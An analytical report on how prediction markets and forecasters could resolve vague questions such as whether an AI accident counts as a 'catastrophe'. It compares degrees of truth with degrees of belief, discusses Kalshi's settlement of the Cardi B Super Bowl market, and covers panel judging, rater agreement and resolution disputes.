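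The pace is also not a probability. If a scenario expects a milestone after 24 months and progress continues steadily at 65 per cent of the predicted speed, the milestone arrives after about 37 months. Someone who knew this would give a probability of 0 to its arriving within 24 months and 1 to its arriving within 40. A real forecaster is unsure whether progress will speed up or slow down, and she can't work out how unsure to be from the 0.65 alone.

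A degree theorist could use the pace to judge a vague claim such as "*AI 2027* is on track". She would need a membership function, just as she needs one to decide how far a death toll counts as a "catastrophe". She might say that the claim is true to degree 0 if the pace is 0.5 or less, to degree 1 if it is 0.9 or more, and to a degree that rises linearly in between. A pace of 0.65 would then make the claim true to degree 0.15/0.4, or about 0.38. Someone who chose a different function would get a different answer from the same grading.

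A market could still pay out according to the pace. Manifold's creators have used percentages in this way for markets on quantities, such as the number of new subscribers to a newsletter. If traders know in advance that each share will pay the pace, up to 1, a resolution of 65 per cent is a measurement and requires no judgement about a vague word.

### What losing traders would ask for

The examples of disputed resolutions come from politics and sport, so they are only indirect evidence about AI risk. The creator of the Manifold question on $1 billion in AI losses planned to resolve it N/A in borderline cases. Questions about AI catastrophes often run for many years, and some disputes over how to resolve them have not happened yet.

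Those arguments get worse when money is at stake. Reeves imagines someone who creates a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets everything on YES. If aliens arrive, he wins. If they don't, he complains that the question never specified extraterrestrial aliens and proposes N/A as a fair compromise. An N/A resolution returns his stake, so he had no chance of losing it. A commenter describes a subtler version in which a trader notices an ambiguity, keeps quiet, bets on the side with the higher reward, and demands N/A if the creator rules against him.

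Reeves takes such demands as a reason to refuse N/A. But the same trader may do even better by demanding a percentage. Suppose he pays 5 cents for each YES share in the AI catastrophe market, and a minor accident injures several people without killing anyone. If the market resolves NO, he loses 5 cents a share, and if it resolves N/A, he gets his 5 cents back. If he can persuade the creator that the accident "counts as 20% YES", he makes a profit of 15 cents a share. Like Tetlock's experts, he is asking for credit because he was almost right, but he also makes money if he gets it.

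Partial resolution lowers the stakes of some disputes. If traders agree that outcome C is a borderline case, a dispute over whether to resolve it at 0.6 or 0.7 is over 10 cents a share, while a yes-or-no dispute is over a dollar. But a creator who allows any percentage gives traders something to argue about even in cases that would have been an easy no.

The creator can prevent much of this by publishing the curve before trading starts. The curve in the running example resolves an accident that kills nobody at 0, so the trader has nothing to negotiate. He can still dispute whether AI caused a particular death, but in outcome B, where 30 people die, adding a death to the count or removing one changes the payout by only 1 cent a share.

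## Whether degrees of truth are being confused with degrees of belief

If a market pays 70 cents a share after outcome C, a newspaper could easily report that the 1,000 deaths were "70 per cent likely to be a catastrophe". A degree theorist would call that a mistake, because her 0.7 measures how well the word "catastrophe" fits an event that everyone already knows about. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) makes the usual distinction between probability, which expresses confidence in a hypothesis whose meaning is fixed, and fuzzy logic, which expresses how well a situation fits a concept whose meaning is graded. But both numbers run from 0 to 1 and people write both as percentages, so they are easy to confuse. One objection to degrees of truth is that people who use them keep confusing the two.

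A more radical objection is that there are no degrees of truth. On this view, 0.7 is a degree of belief that reflects uncertainty about the word "catastrophe". The philosopher Timothy Williamson, a leading defender of the epistemic theory, takes this to be uncertainty about where the word's boundary lies, while Daniel Lassiter, who studies meaning in natural language, takes it to be uncertainty about how other people will use the word.

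### Learning all the facts

One way to tell a degree of truth from a degree of belief is to find out everything about the event and see whether the number changes. *Fuzzy Time in LTL* (2012), a paper on a logic for reasoning about time, uses the example of power outages. A forecaster may give a probability of 3.8 per cent to an outage tomorrow. Once tomorrow is over she can check, and the probability becomes 0 or 1. If the forecast is that "the number of power outages will be low", she can count the outages and still be unsure whether to call the number low. The paper goes too far in concluding that this second forecast is beyond probability theory, since she can give a probability to each number of outages and average the degrees of truth, weighted by those probabilities, as Smith does.

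James Bezdek, a computer scientist who defended fuzzy logic, illustrated the contrast with two bottles found by someone who has spent a week in the desert without a drink. The green bottle belongs to the set of drinkable liquids to degree 0.91, and the brown bottle has a 0.91 chance of being drinkable. She should take the green one, because something drinkable to degree 0.91 must be close to a perfect drink, perhaps slightly muddy water, while the brown bottle has a 9 per cent chance of holding something like acid. If a chemist then finds beer in the green bottle and acid in the brown one, the green bottle's degree of membership stays at 0.91, but the brown bottle's probability of being drinkable falls to 0.

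The example shows that the two numbers can justify different choices. It also relies on a sensible membership function, because if clear water with a trace of slow poison counted as drinkable to degree 0.91, the green bottle could kill her too. A defender of bivalence would say that she needs to know what may be in each bottle, and that a label reading "muddy water" would help her more than one reading "0.91".

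The test doesn't refute Williamson either. It shows that the 0.7 for outcome C doesn't express doubt about the death toll, but he thinks the position of the boundary is also a fact. On his view, someone who knew both would replace 0.7 with 0 or 1, and the green bottle keeps its 0.91 only because a chemist can't discover where "drinkable" stops.

### Probabilists against fuzzy logicians

Researchers in artificial intelligence argued about this in the 1980s, while trying to build programs that could reason under uncertainty. Cheeseman (1985), in *In Defense of Probability*, called fuzzy logic and several other alternatives to probability "at best unnecessary and at worst misleading". He thought Zadeh had invented fuzzy sets because of the fallacy that probabilities must be frequencies. A vague boundary has no obvious frequency, but if probability measures belief, we can have probabilities about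 vague boundaries too. The statistician Dennis Lindley (1987) agreed, arguing in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* that probability is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty. He challenged anyone to find something that the alternatives did better.

Cheeseman's main argument starts from requirements for any numerical measure of plausibility. For example, evidence that makes a statement more plausible must make its negation less plausible, and the order in which we consider evidence must not matter. Richard Cox had shown that a measure which meets such requirements obeys the laws of probability. Fuzzy logic breaks those laws, so it must violate one of the requirements.

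This is a good argument against using the minimum rule for beliefs. But the requirements concern evidence, and a degree theorist's 0.7 for outcome C doesn't depend on evidence that might still come in. She can accept everything Cheeseman concludes about belief and still keep her degrees of truth. The argument is a bigger problem for Smith, because his formula carries the minimum rule's partly true contradictions over into belief.

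Cheeseman also proposes a replacement for fuzzy sets. He defines a set by a typical member, or prototype, and an object belongs to the set to the extent that its features would be likely if it were a member. This probability seems to be the wrong way round, because an event that kills exactly 100,000 people is clearly a catastrophe, yet that exact toll would be very unlikely even if we knew a catastrophe had happened. The likelihoods would need rescaling before they could serve as a membership function. In a second paper, *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning*, Cheeseman claims that the fuzzy approaches have exactly the same representation as the probabilistic ones.

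On the other side, Zadeh (1985), in *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*, asked how a probabilist would represent "it is very likely that Mary is young". The sentence expresses an uncertain belief about Mary's age using the vague word "young", so anyone who takes it seriously has to account for both the uncertainty and the vagueness.

Other defenders, such as the engineer Bart Kosko, were less careful. Kosko distinguished fuzziness, which concerns how far something occurs, from randomness, which concerns whether it occurs. Yet when he explains the sorites in *Introduction to Fuzzy Set Theory* (1990), he writes that after someone removes a grain from a heap we have "some nonzero doubt" about whether a heap remains, and he subtracts this doubt from 1 to get the degree of truth. He adds that the argument would still hold in a universe with no creatures to doubt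 anything. If so, "doubt" is the wrong word, and his use of it is a clear example of the confusion his critics complained about.

Kosko also tried to derive probability from fuzziness. In *Fuzziness vs. Probability*, he treats the frequency of successful trials as the degree to which all the trials are successful, which is the sum of the degrees of success divided by the number of trials. If five out of ten AI accidents are clearly catastrophes and five clearly are not, the degree to which all ten are catastrophes is 5/10, or 0.5. If each of the ten instead kills 173 people, and so is a catastrophe to degree 0.5, the sum is still 5 and the result is still 0.5. The formula therefore doesn't distinguish a mixture of clear cases from a set of borderline ones, which is the distinction that the bottles example illustrates.

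In *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (2013), a reply to Cheeseman that dates from the late 1980s, Dubois and Prade point out that the two sides sometimes used the same equation. Zadeh had defined the probability of a fuzzy event in 1968 as what this report calls its expected truth value, and one of Cheeseman's equations is identical. A probabilist and a fuzzy logician could therefore both forecast 0.049 in the running example and disagree only about what the 0.3 and the 0.7 that go into it mean.

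In *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* (2001), the same two researchers traced the whole quarrel to "the unfortunate confusion between degrees of belief and what logicians call 'degrees of truth'". They argued that degrees of truth are usually truth-functional, whereas degrees of belief cannot be. A fair coin raises the same problem as the twin events did. On a single toss, "heads" and "tails" each deserve a degree of belief of 0.5, but "heads and tails" deserves 0 while "heads and heads" deserves 0.5.

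This gives us a second way to distinguish degrees of truth from degrees of belief, but it works only for theories such as Smith's, in which degrees of truth are truth-functional. Edgington's verities, like degrees of belief, are not truth-functional, so this test can't tell them apart.

### Is the 0.7 a guess about a boundary?

Dubois and Prade agree with Cheeseman that vagueness is uncertainty about meaning, and that we can represent it by a probability distribution over possible meanings. For example, "young" might cover ages up to 25, 30 or 35. The degree to which a 28-year-old woman is young is then the total probability of the meanings that include her. Outcome C's 0.7 came from the 100 acceptable lines for "catastrophe" in the same way.

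They nevertheless insist that the result is a grade of truth. They argue that if "young" stood for a fixed range of ages, the probability that Mary was young would be 0 or 1 once we knew her age, so a value in between shows that "young" is not an ordinary event. But this follows only if we also know the range, and Williamson would say that we don't.

In *Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases*, Lawry (2014) describes a witness who has to decide how strongly she believes that a robber was short. She may be unsure how tall he was and where "short" stops. Lawry treats both as uncertainty that probability can measure. No authority can tell her the correct boundary, so she can rely only on how other people use the word. He considers this broadly in keeping with Lassiter's view.

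Lassiter's version has an advantage over Williamson's because it appeals to ordinary facts. It also explains what we learn when someone uses a vague word. Suppose a reader sees the headline "AI catastrophe" and knows nothing else. If journalists would use the word for outcome B with probability 0.3, for C with probability 0.7 and for D with certainty, the reader should give the three outcomes probabilities of about 0.37, 0.43 and 0.20. Williams's method for supposing that there is a catastrophe gave the same figures, but Lassiter's version doesn't need degrees of truth to get them.

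If the 0.7 is the share of speakers who would call outcome C a catastrophe, as in voting semantics, the figure stays the same even when we know everything about how they speak. But we don't need to add that the statement is 0.7 true.

If 100 speakers instead all answer "sort of", they agree on how to use the word, so there is no disagreement to be uncertain about, yet the event is still borderline. Lawry similarly argues that someone who knows the robber's exact height may also know that he is a borderline case of "short". A court could convict the witness of perjury for calling a very tall man short, but it would not convict her for saying this of a man of middling height, even though the statement wouldn't be clearly true. Lawry therefore gives "short" two thresholds, one below which it clearly applies and a higher one above which it clearly doesn't, and lets people be uncertain about both.

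Lawry also cites an experiment by the philosopher David Ripley, who showed people a circle at various distances from a square. Someone who is only unsure where "near" stops should never agree that the circle both is and isn't near the square. Ripley found some evidence that people are more willing to agree that it is both in borderline cases, though Lawry calls the results somewhat inconclusive.

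This counts against the view that all our doubt about "catastrophe" is doubt about where its boundary lies. But it supports only a middle category between "clearly a catastrophe" and "clearly not". Even if a hundred people say "sort of", that gives us no reason to prefer a degree of truth of 0.7 to one of 0.6.

### How Kalshi arrived at 26 cents

Real prediction markets showed in February 2026 how easily degrees of truth and degrees of belief can be confused. Kalshi and Polymarket had both let people bet on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in the Super Bowl halftime show. She danced on a porch with other celebrities during Bad Bunny's set and mouthed words to the song, though according to the law firm Steptoe she had no microphone.

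Kalshi paused trading and settled the market at the last traded price, so each Yes contract paid 26 cents and each No contract 74 cents. Someone who had bought Yes at 10 cents made 16 cents, and someone who had paid 60 cents lost 34. Polymarket resolved its own market Yes.

The 0.26 looks like a verdict that she had performed to degree 0.26. On Manifold, a creator who resolves at a percentage may be making that sort of judgement. Kalshi wasn't. According to Front Office Sports' *Cardi B Is Cautionary Tale for Prediction Markets* (2026), it took the last price to be "fair value". A price set before settlement measures what traders expect a contract to pay, and they could have arrived at 26 cents in several ways:

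- They thought there was a 26 per cent chance that she had sung aloud, and expected Kalshi to apply its rules exactly.
- They were sure that she had only mouthed the words, and saw a 26 per cent chance that Kalshi would count this as singing.
- They all agreed that she had performed to degree 0.6 in the ordinary sense of the word, but saw only a 26 per cent chance of a Yes.

Part of the doubt was also about a fact. Kalshi's rulebook excluded "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments". A spokesperson told CBS News, in *Dispute over Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo roils prediction markets* (2026), that the rules were clear but that "it was unclear if she was 'singing'". A recording from close by might have settled that. *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo* (Cohen 2026) reports that the settlement notice instead cited ambiguity over whether Cardi B's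 attendance was "a qualifying 'performance'". Both problems may have been present, since murmuring along to a song is a borderline case of singing. But if the only question was whether she had made a sound, the doubt did not involve degrees of truth.

Under Polymarket's rules, the market resolved Yes if she "performs live and in person". A note added that taking part without singing was enough, and some traders complained that the note had appeared only after the show. Under that rule, the two platforms were settling different questions, so Polymarket's Yes doesn't show that Kalshi's 0.26 was too low.

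At least one Kalshi trader complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US agency that regulates prediction markets. The trader held Yes contracts and received $1,300 instead of $5,000. The trader alleges that Kalshi broke the Commodity Exchange Act and wants the remaining $3,700. The agency declined to comment to CBS News. Steptoe writes that the agency quickly distanced itself from the dispute, stressing that each market runs on its own rulebook, which the agency does not write. Steptoe reports no ruling on the complaint.

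Kalshi's solution, which had the same effect as making everybody sell at the market price, has some merit. It works less well if traders expect it. Let p be the price of a Yes share, q the chance of a Yes if the platform gives a verdict, and r the chance that the share settles at its last price instead. The share is then worth rp + (1 − r)q. The price equals this value only when (1 − r)(p − q) = 0, so p = q unless r is 1. If traders think a verdict is at all possible, the right price is therefore still q. If they are certain there won't be one, any price matches the share's value, because the share will pay whatever it trades at, whether that is 26 cents or 80.

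The trouble starts well before r reaches 1. At r = 0.9, a trader who finds a share 10 cents too cheap can expect to gain only 1 cent by buying it. If the market settles at the last price, someone who holds 10,000 Yes shares gains $100 for every cent she adds to that price. A market on AI catastrophes that used this rule might pay 26 cents or 90 cents after outcome C, depending on what traders had expected the resolver to do, while the published curve would pay 70 cents.

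### Two meanings of 0.5

Suppose an official asks an adviser whether an AI system that runs part of the power grid will cause a catastrophe, and the adviser answers "0.5". He might mean that the system will certainly cause an accident that kills 173 people, which is a catastrophe to degree 0.5. Or he might mean that there is an even chance of outcome A, in which nobody dies, and outcome D, in which 100,000 people die. Smith's formula gives a degree of belief of 0.5 in both cases.

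The official can shut the system down, which would prevent any accident but would kill 1,000 people, because hospitals depend on the grid. She may also be able to run a test that shows exactly what will happen. All these figures are invented.

| Expected deaths | Certain half-catastrophe | Even chance of a full one |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 173 | 50,000 |
| Shut the system down | 1,000 | 1,000 |
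| Test first, then choose | 173 | 500 |

If the half-catastrophe is certain, the test is useless, and she should leave the system running and prepare the hospitals for casualties. If there is an even chance of a full catastrophe, she should run the test, or shut the system down if she can't. An adviser who says only "0.5" could mean either case, so she wouldn't know which to do.

A probability of 0.5 does not show how much evidence it is based on. Dubois and Prade compare a coin that nobody has tested with one that has landed heads half the time in a million tosses. We are equally unsure how either coin will land next, but we can hope to learn much only from tossing the untested one. They propose recording the support for each outcome separately. The well-tested coin gets 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails, and the untested coin gets 0 for both.

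Cheeseman replies that one number is enough unless we can collect more evidence. In his example, a black box produces decimal digits. Before we have seen any, the probability that the next one is a 7 is 0.1. After 10,000 digits in which each appeared equally often, it is still 0.1, and we should bet the same way on the next digit. The 10,000 digits change only how far we expect further digits to move our estimate.

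Cheeseman's argument does not support Smith's claim that a person has only one degree of belief in a vague statement, as the grid example shows. Even if no test is available, the official should shut the system down in one case and not in the other. Cheeseman's argument applies to statements that will turn out either true or false, where the consequences depend only on which. A vague statement can also turn out half true, and the consequences may then be nowhere near halfway between those of its being true and those of its being false.

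One number is enough when the consequences are proportional to the degree of truth, because the average consequence then depends only on the average degree. For example, a trader in a contract that pays t dollars needs only the 0.049 if she cares only about her average profit. Deaths are not proportional to the degree of truth. On the curve for "catastrophe", the first 173 deaths raise the degree from 0 to 0.5, and the next 99,827 raise it from 0.5 to 1.

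Smith can still explain the official's different decisions by her other beliefs, but this doesn't help someone who receives the 0.5 without knowing those beliefs.

### Reporting a distribution over degrees

A remedy is to publish the probability of each degree, not just the average. In the running example, the forecaster would report the four degrees and their probabilities instead of 0.049. A platform could score this forecast with the continuous ranked probability score, using degrees instead of death tolls.

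The table compares her with two other forecasters whose average is also 0.049. All three would get the same direct Brier score, 0.424, if outcome C happened and the question resolved at 0.7. Lower is better for both scores.

| Forecast | Average | Ranked probability score at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The running example | 0.049 | 0.612 |
| 7 per cent chance of degree 0.7, otherwise 0 | 0.049 | 0.605 |
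| 4.9 per cent chance of degree 1, otherwise 0 | 0.049 | 0.634 |

The forecaster who expected a borderline case if anything happened now does best, and the one who expected only clear cases does worst. The differences are small because all three thought that probably nothing would happen.

A forecaster could use Lawry's two thresholds to give a shorter report, stating the probability that the statement will be clearly true and the probability that it will at least be acceptable to assert. These are 0 and 1 for a certain half-catastrophe, and 0.5 and 0.5 for an even chance of a full one. Lawry defines a degree of truth as the midpoint, which is 0.5 in both cases, so the midpoint alone would not distinguish them. Readers would need to know what the pair means, however, because Dubois and Prade use a range from 0 to 1 for someone who has no evidence either way.

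For "catastrophe", a distribution over death tolls is still better than any of these, because anyone with the published curve can convert the tolls into degrees. A distribution over degrees is more useful for "loss of control", which has no agreed unit.

*Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability* (2024) makes a related proposal for weather forecasts. It would give each outcome a degree of possibility, which gives up some precision to show how much the forecaster doesn't know. The paper also uses a membership function for "deep" snow, and Dubois and Prade's work shows how the same curve can represent degrees of possibility. If all we know is that the snow is deep, the degree to which 20 centimetres counts as deep becomes the degree to which it is possible that the depth is 20 centimetres. It is not the degree to which "the snow is 20 centimetres deep" is true, since that statement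 is either true or false. A forecaster who published such a curve would have to say whether it showed the degree to which each depth counts as deep or the degree to which each depth is possible.

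## Who sets the degree, and how precisely

Outcome C, with its 1,000 deaths, is a catastrophe to degree 0.7 only because that number was invented for the example. It is hard to think of a fact about English that would make 0.70 correct and 0.71 wrong. Philosophers call this the problem of artificial precision. *The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness* (2013) tentatively traces the phrase to a 1979 article by Susan Haack. Fermüller considers the problem a major objection to fuzzy logic. We easily understand "Peter is a rather nice guy", but it seems virtually impossible to defend the view that this sentence means Peter is nice to degree 0.873.

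Štěpánek (2019), in *Three-Valued Plurivaluationism and the Higher-Order Vagueness*, imagines refining a measurement of a man's height from 1.82 metres to 1.82436738 metres. The extra precision would bring us no closer to knowing whether he is tall, and presumably no closer to knowing how true it is that he is tall.

### Sharp lines at both ends of the curve

The theory was supposed to remove the sharp line between catastrophes and lesser accidents. But the curve for "catastrophe" reaches 1 at exactly 100,000 deaths, which creates a new sharp line between events that are wholly catastrophes and events that are not quite. There is another at the bottom, because an accident that kills one person is a catastrophe to degree 0.01, though most people would say it isn't one at all. Štěpánek thinks such boundaries are completely arbitrary, and that nobody who relies on a single curve can justify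 where they fall.

Adding a zone of events that are borderline cases of "wholly a catastrophe" would not remove the sharp lines, because the new zone would need edges too. Štěpánek quotes the philosopher Mark Sainsbury's warning that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this kind of vagueness with twilight, which is borderline between day and night but has no clear beginning of its own.

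Smith answers the complaint by splitting it into two problems. A smooth curve avoids the jolt problem, since an event with 99,999 deaths falls short of degree 1 by less than a millionth. It doesn't solve the location problem, which is that nothing justifies putting the boundary in one place rather than another. A curve that approached 1 without ever reaching it would have no upper boundary, but then even an event that killed a billion people would not be wholly a catastrophe.

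### Many acceptable curves

Smith's solution to the location problem is fuzzy plurivaluationism. On this view, the way people use a vague word rules out many membership functions but leaves a set of acceptable ones, none of them uniquely correct. Běhounek (2012), in *Plurivaluationistic Models of Vagueness in Logic-based Fuzzy Mathematics*, lists what usage settles about "tall". Taller people are tall to a higher degree, the actor Christopher Lee is definitely tall, Michael J. Fox is definitely not, and small differences in height make only small differences in tallness. Usage doesn't settle whether a man of 1.86 metres is tall to degree 0.8 or 0.9.

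Suppose that a strict and a lenient curve for "catastrophe" are both acceptable, along with the original one between them.

| | Probability | Strict curve | Original curve | Lenient curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A (0 deaths) | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome B (30 deaths) | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Outcome C (1,000 deaths) | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Outcome D (100,000 deaths) | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
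| Expected truth value | | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.058 |

If no acceptable curve lies outside these two, outcome C is a catastrophe to a degree between 0.6 and 0.8, and the expected truth value is between 0.040 and 0.058. Běhounek argues that we should trust only results that hold on every acceptable curve. C is more truly a catastrophe than B on all of them, but the figure of 0.049 depends on which curve is used.

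Fermüller points out that this also answers Weatherson's worry that, if truth has numerical degrees, any two statements can be ranked by how true they are. "Peter is nice" can be truer than "Peter is small" on one acceptable interpretation and less true on another, so there may be no fact about which is truer. Likewise, it may be unsettled whether it is truer to call outcome C a catastrophe or a loss of control.

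The width of the range depends on which curves are acceptable, though, and usage may not rule out many. For "catastrophe", Běhounek's conditions are that no deaths means degree 0, 100,000 deaths means degree 1, more deaths never lower the degree, and one more death never changes it much. A curve that stays almost at 0 up to 1,000 deaths and then climbs evenly to 1 meets all of them and gives an expected truth value of about 0.010. A curve that climbs from 0 to 1 over the first 30 deaths gives 0.100, and no death adds more than 0.034 to the degree. These values are ten times apart, and they are the same extremes that sharp lines gave. If 0.034 is too big a change and the most a death may add is 0.02, the upper limit falls to 0.076. So how much a forecaster can learn from the theory depends on what counts as a "small" change, which is also vague.

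### What makes a curve acceptable?

Dividing curves into acceptable and unacceptable ones still requires a sharp line. If a curve that gives outcome C a degree of 0.60 is acceptable, someone will ask whether one that gives it 0.59 is too. Štěpánek considers two responses. A plurivaluationist can say that "acceptable" is vague, which leads to an infinite regress, or accept every interpretation, including those on which a word applies to everything or to nothing. He finds nothing inherently wrong with accepting them all, since almost nobody would use the strange ones. But accepting them all would not help a resolver, because outcome C could then have any degree from 0 to 1, and so could outcome A, in which nobody dies.

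According to Williams, Smith argues instead that "acceptable interpretation" isn't vague but may be "cloudy", meaning that it has several acceptable meanings, each of which can draw a precise boundary. It would then be unsettled which of those boundaries is the right one. Williams doubts that the theory can avoid vague words in its own foundations, because linguists specify what words mean in ordinary vague language, and the trouble with "small" suggests he is right.

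Smith's defence also makes degrees of truth less necessary. If a sharp boundary is harmless as long as its position is unsettled, the 100 acceptable minimum death tolls for "catastrophe" would solve the location problem as well as a set of curves. Smith rejects using such minimums, a view Štěpánek calls classical plurivaluationism, because truth still jumps from 0 to 1 at each one. He therefore needs his Closeness principle to justify the curves, and a reader who doesn't find that principle compelling can use the minimums instead.

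### Exact credences

If 0.7 is too precise for a degree of truth, the other numbers in the table may also be too precise, such as 0.03 for the forecaster's belief that outcome C will happen. Mahtani raises this problem in a chapter of Dietz's *Vagueness and Rationality in Language Use and Cognition* (2019). Her example is the proposition that her neighbour has at least one tin of sardines in the kitchen cupboard. A reader who had to state a credence might say 0.352, but could just as easily have said 0.353.

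A common response is to represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions rather than just one. This set closely resembles Smith's set of curves. Mahtani prefers to call the word "credence" vague and apply supervaluationism to sentences that contain it.

Smith thinks exact credences are easier to defend than exact degrees of truth. According to Dietz's summary of Smith's chapter in the same book, Smith distinguishes credence as how far the evidence justifies a belief from credence as a person's disposition to act on a proposition. He grants that an exact number is open to the same objection in the first sense, but thinks it is defensible in the second. A disposition could have an exact strength even if the person can't report it, whereas the meaning of "catastrophe" can't be more exact than the usage that determines it.

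This difference is real, but it doesn't show that dispositions are exact. Someone who would say 0.352 on one occasion and 0.353 on another may have no settled disposition to bet, just as English has no settled curve for "catastrophe".

A forecast combines both kinds of imprecision. Suppose the forecaster can say only that outcome C has a probability between 0.02 and 0.04, with any change in it offset by the probability of outcome A. Her expected truth value then lies between 0.034 (low probability, strict curve) and 0.066 (high probability, lenient curve). More research on AI accidents could narrow the range of probabilities, but narrowing the range of degrees would require a decision about how to use the word.

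### What people say about borderline cases

Experiments on how people use vague words might help with that decision. Sam Alxatib and Jeffry Pelletier (2011) asked people about men of different heights, including whether a given man was "tall and not tall". Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Vagueness* reports that people were somewhat willing to agree with such apparent contradictions, as were participants in Ripley's 2011 experiment with the circle and the square.

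Taken at face value, this favours either the minimum rule or the view that borderline statements are both true and false, over epistemicism and Edgington's theory.

But the people in the studies may not have heard a contradiction. They may have called a man tall by one standard and not tall by another. Ripley compared this explanation with the view that a man can really be both tall and not tall. He proved that every model of one kind has an equivalent model of the other, and concluded that no data from these studies could distinguish the two explanations. The proof relies on some flexibility about what counts as a context.

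Uli Sauerland tested truth-functional rules more directly. He asked whether people who considered two statements, A and B, equally true would also consider "A and not A" as true as "A and not B". Any truth-functional rule for "and" implies that they should. Sauerland found some evidence of a difference, which is a problem for every such rule.

It doesn't help Edgington either, because she gives contradictions a verity of 0, yet people agreed with them more than with the ordinary conjunctions. Perhaps people hear "tall and not tall" as a stock way of saying "borderline", but don't hear "tall and not old" that way. If so, their agreement is evidence of how they understood the sentence, and very little evidence of its degree of truth.

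Another experiment, by Galit Sassoon, tested whether people rank things by compound descriptions such as "tall and old". Suppose two men are the same height but one is older. If "tall and old" has a numerical degree, either one man is more tall and old than the other or they are equally so. On theories without such degrees, none of these descriptions should seem right. The results tended to favour these theories, with caveats. A panel should therefore be wary of giving a single number to "a catastrophe and a loss of control".

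These experiments tested the logic of vague words, so a resolver can't use them to choose a curve. Researchers could estimate one by asking many people to what degree each of several death tolls counts as a catastrophe. The average curve would describe usage better than one a single resolver made up, but it would not show that the people who gave higher or lower answers were wrong.

### Two ways for a panel to reach 0.7

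A platform without a curve can ask each judge on a panel for a degree and take the average, or ask each for a yes or no and report the share who said yes. Both methods can give 0.7 for outcome C, but they measure different things. The table shows three invented panels of ten, in which a judge votes yes if she thinks the statement is more than half true.

| Opinions about outcome C | Average degree | Share of yes votes |
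|---|---|---|
| All ten judges say 0.7 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Seven say 1 and three say 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Seven say 0.6 and three say 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

If all ten judges say 0.7, they agree that outcome C is a borderline case, but in a yes-or-no vote they would all say yes. The average is also 0.7 if seven judges say 1 and three say 0, although none of them then thinks the case is borderline. An average of degrees measures how well the judges think the word fits, while a share of votes measures how many of them have a cutoff at or below 1,000 deaths. If a platform published all ten answers, readers could see whether the judges agreed that the case was borderline or were split between yes and no.

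But judges might not vote in such an orderly way. Williams contrasts Smith's view of belief with the possibility that someone who knows all the facts has conflicting dispositions, and judges a 0.7-true statement true 70 per cent of the time and false the rest. He regards this as a radically different view of what vague sentences do in our lives, even though the degrees are the same. Ten such judges would cast about seven yes votes even if they all had the same opinion of outcome C.

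The share would then depend partly on luck. If each judge independently has a 70 per cent chance of voting yes, the share has a standard deviation of about 0.14 for ten judges. It would take about 2,100 judges to reduce this to 0.01, the difference between 0.70 and 0.71. A panel of ten can't return 0.71, because its share is always a multiple of 0.1.

### Agreement between raters

A platform can test whether its judges agree by having them rate the same events separately. Commentators disagreed publicly about whether the Hugging Face intrusion was a loss of control, which suggests that raters would often disagree too. But those commentators weren't applying a common scale, which Apollo's grades would provide.

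A high rate of agreement can be misleading when most events are easy to judge. Suppose two raters go through 100 AI incidents and decide which were catastrophes. They both say no to 90 and yes to 2, and each says yes to 4 that the other rejects. They agree on 92 per cent of the incidents, but on only two of the ten that either rater called a catastrophe. Each says yes to 6 per cent of the incidents, and two raters who did so at random would agree 0.06² + 0.94² = 88.7 per cent of the time. A standard measure called kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.92 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. Perfect agreement would give 1.

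When raters give degrees, how they disagree also matters. A judge who follows the strict curve and one who follows the lenient curve give different degrees to both B and C, but they never disagree about which event is more of a catastrophe. A platform that knows about this difference can correct for it. It can't correct for judges who rank the events in different orders, and those judges may not be judging the same thing.

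### Anchors, interests and tables

Numbers that judges have just seen may also influence them, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If the market price after outcome C is 90 cents, a judge who would have said 0.7 might say 0.8. Traders set that price by predicting the panel, so the panel would partly be following a prediction of itself. Judges can write down their degrees before they see one another's, but a public price is hard to hide from them.

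A judge with money at stake is a more obvious problem. Suppose ten judges honestly think 0.7 is right, but one of them owns 10,000 YES shares and says 1. The average rises to 0.73, and she makes an extra $300. If the panel used the median, she would gain nothing, because the median would still be 0.7. In a yes-or-no vote, she could raise the payout by 10 cents a share, and gain $1,000, by switching from an honest no to a yes. But for the panel on which seven judges say 1 and three say 0, the median is 1, which hides the split. The simplest precaution is to bar judges from trading in the market.

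A platform can avoid much of this by having the judges rate invented events with 30, 1,000 and 100,000 deaths before trading opens. It could then publish the ratings in a table, with a rule for the death tolls in between. The judges would have no market price to anchor on, and nobody would yet know which ratings would make money.

This also makes the objection about 0.70 and 0.71 much weaker. The table, like a law that sets a threshold of 50 deaths, doesn't have to report a fact about English. Běhounek accepts that engineers choose a particular membership function in the same way and that this may work well, but warns that some results may be artefacts of the choice. The forecast of 0.049 is such an artefact, so a platform that published it should publish the table next to it.

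Rounding the degrees to one decimal place would bring back the jumps, though it might seem more honest. On the original curve, an event with 2,154 deaths would resolve at 0.7 and one with 2,155 at 0.8, so a single disputed death would change the payout by 10 cents a share, compared with about three thousandths of a cent without rounding.
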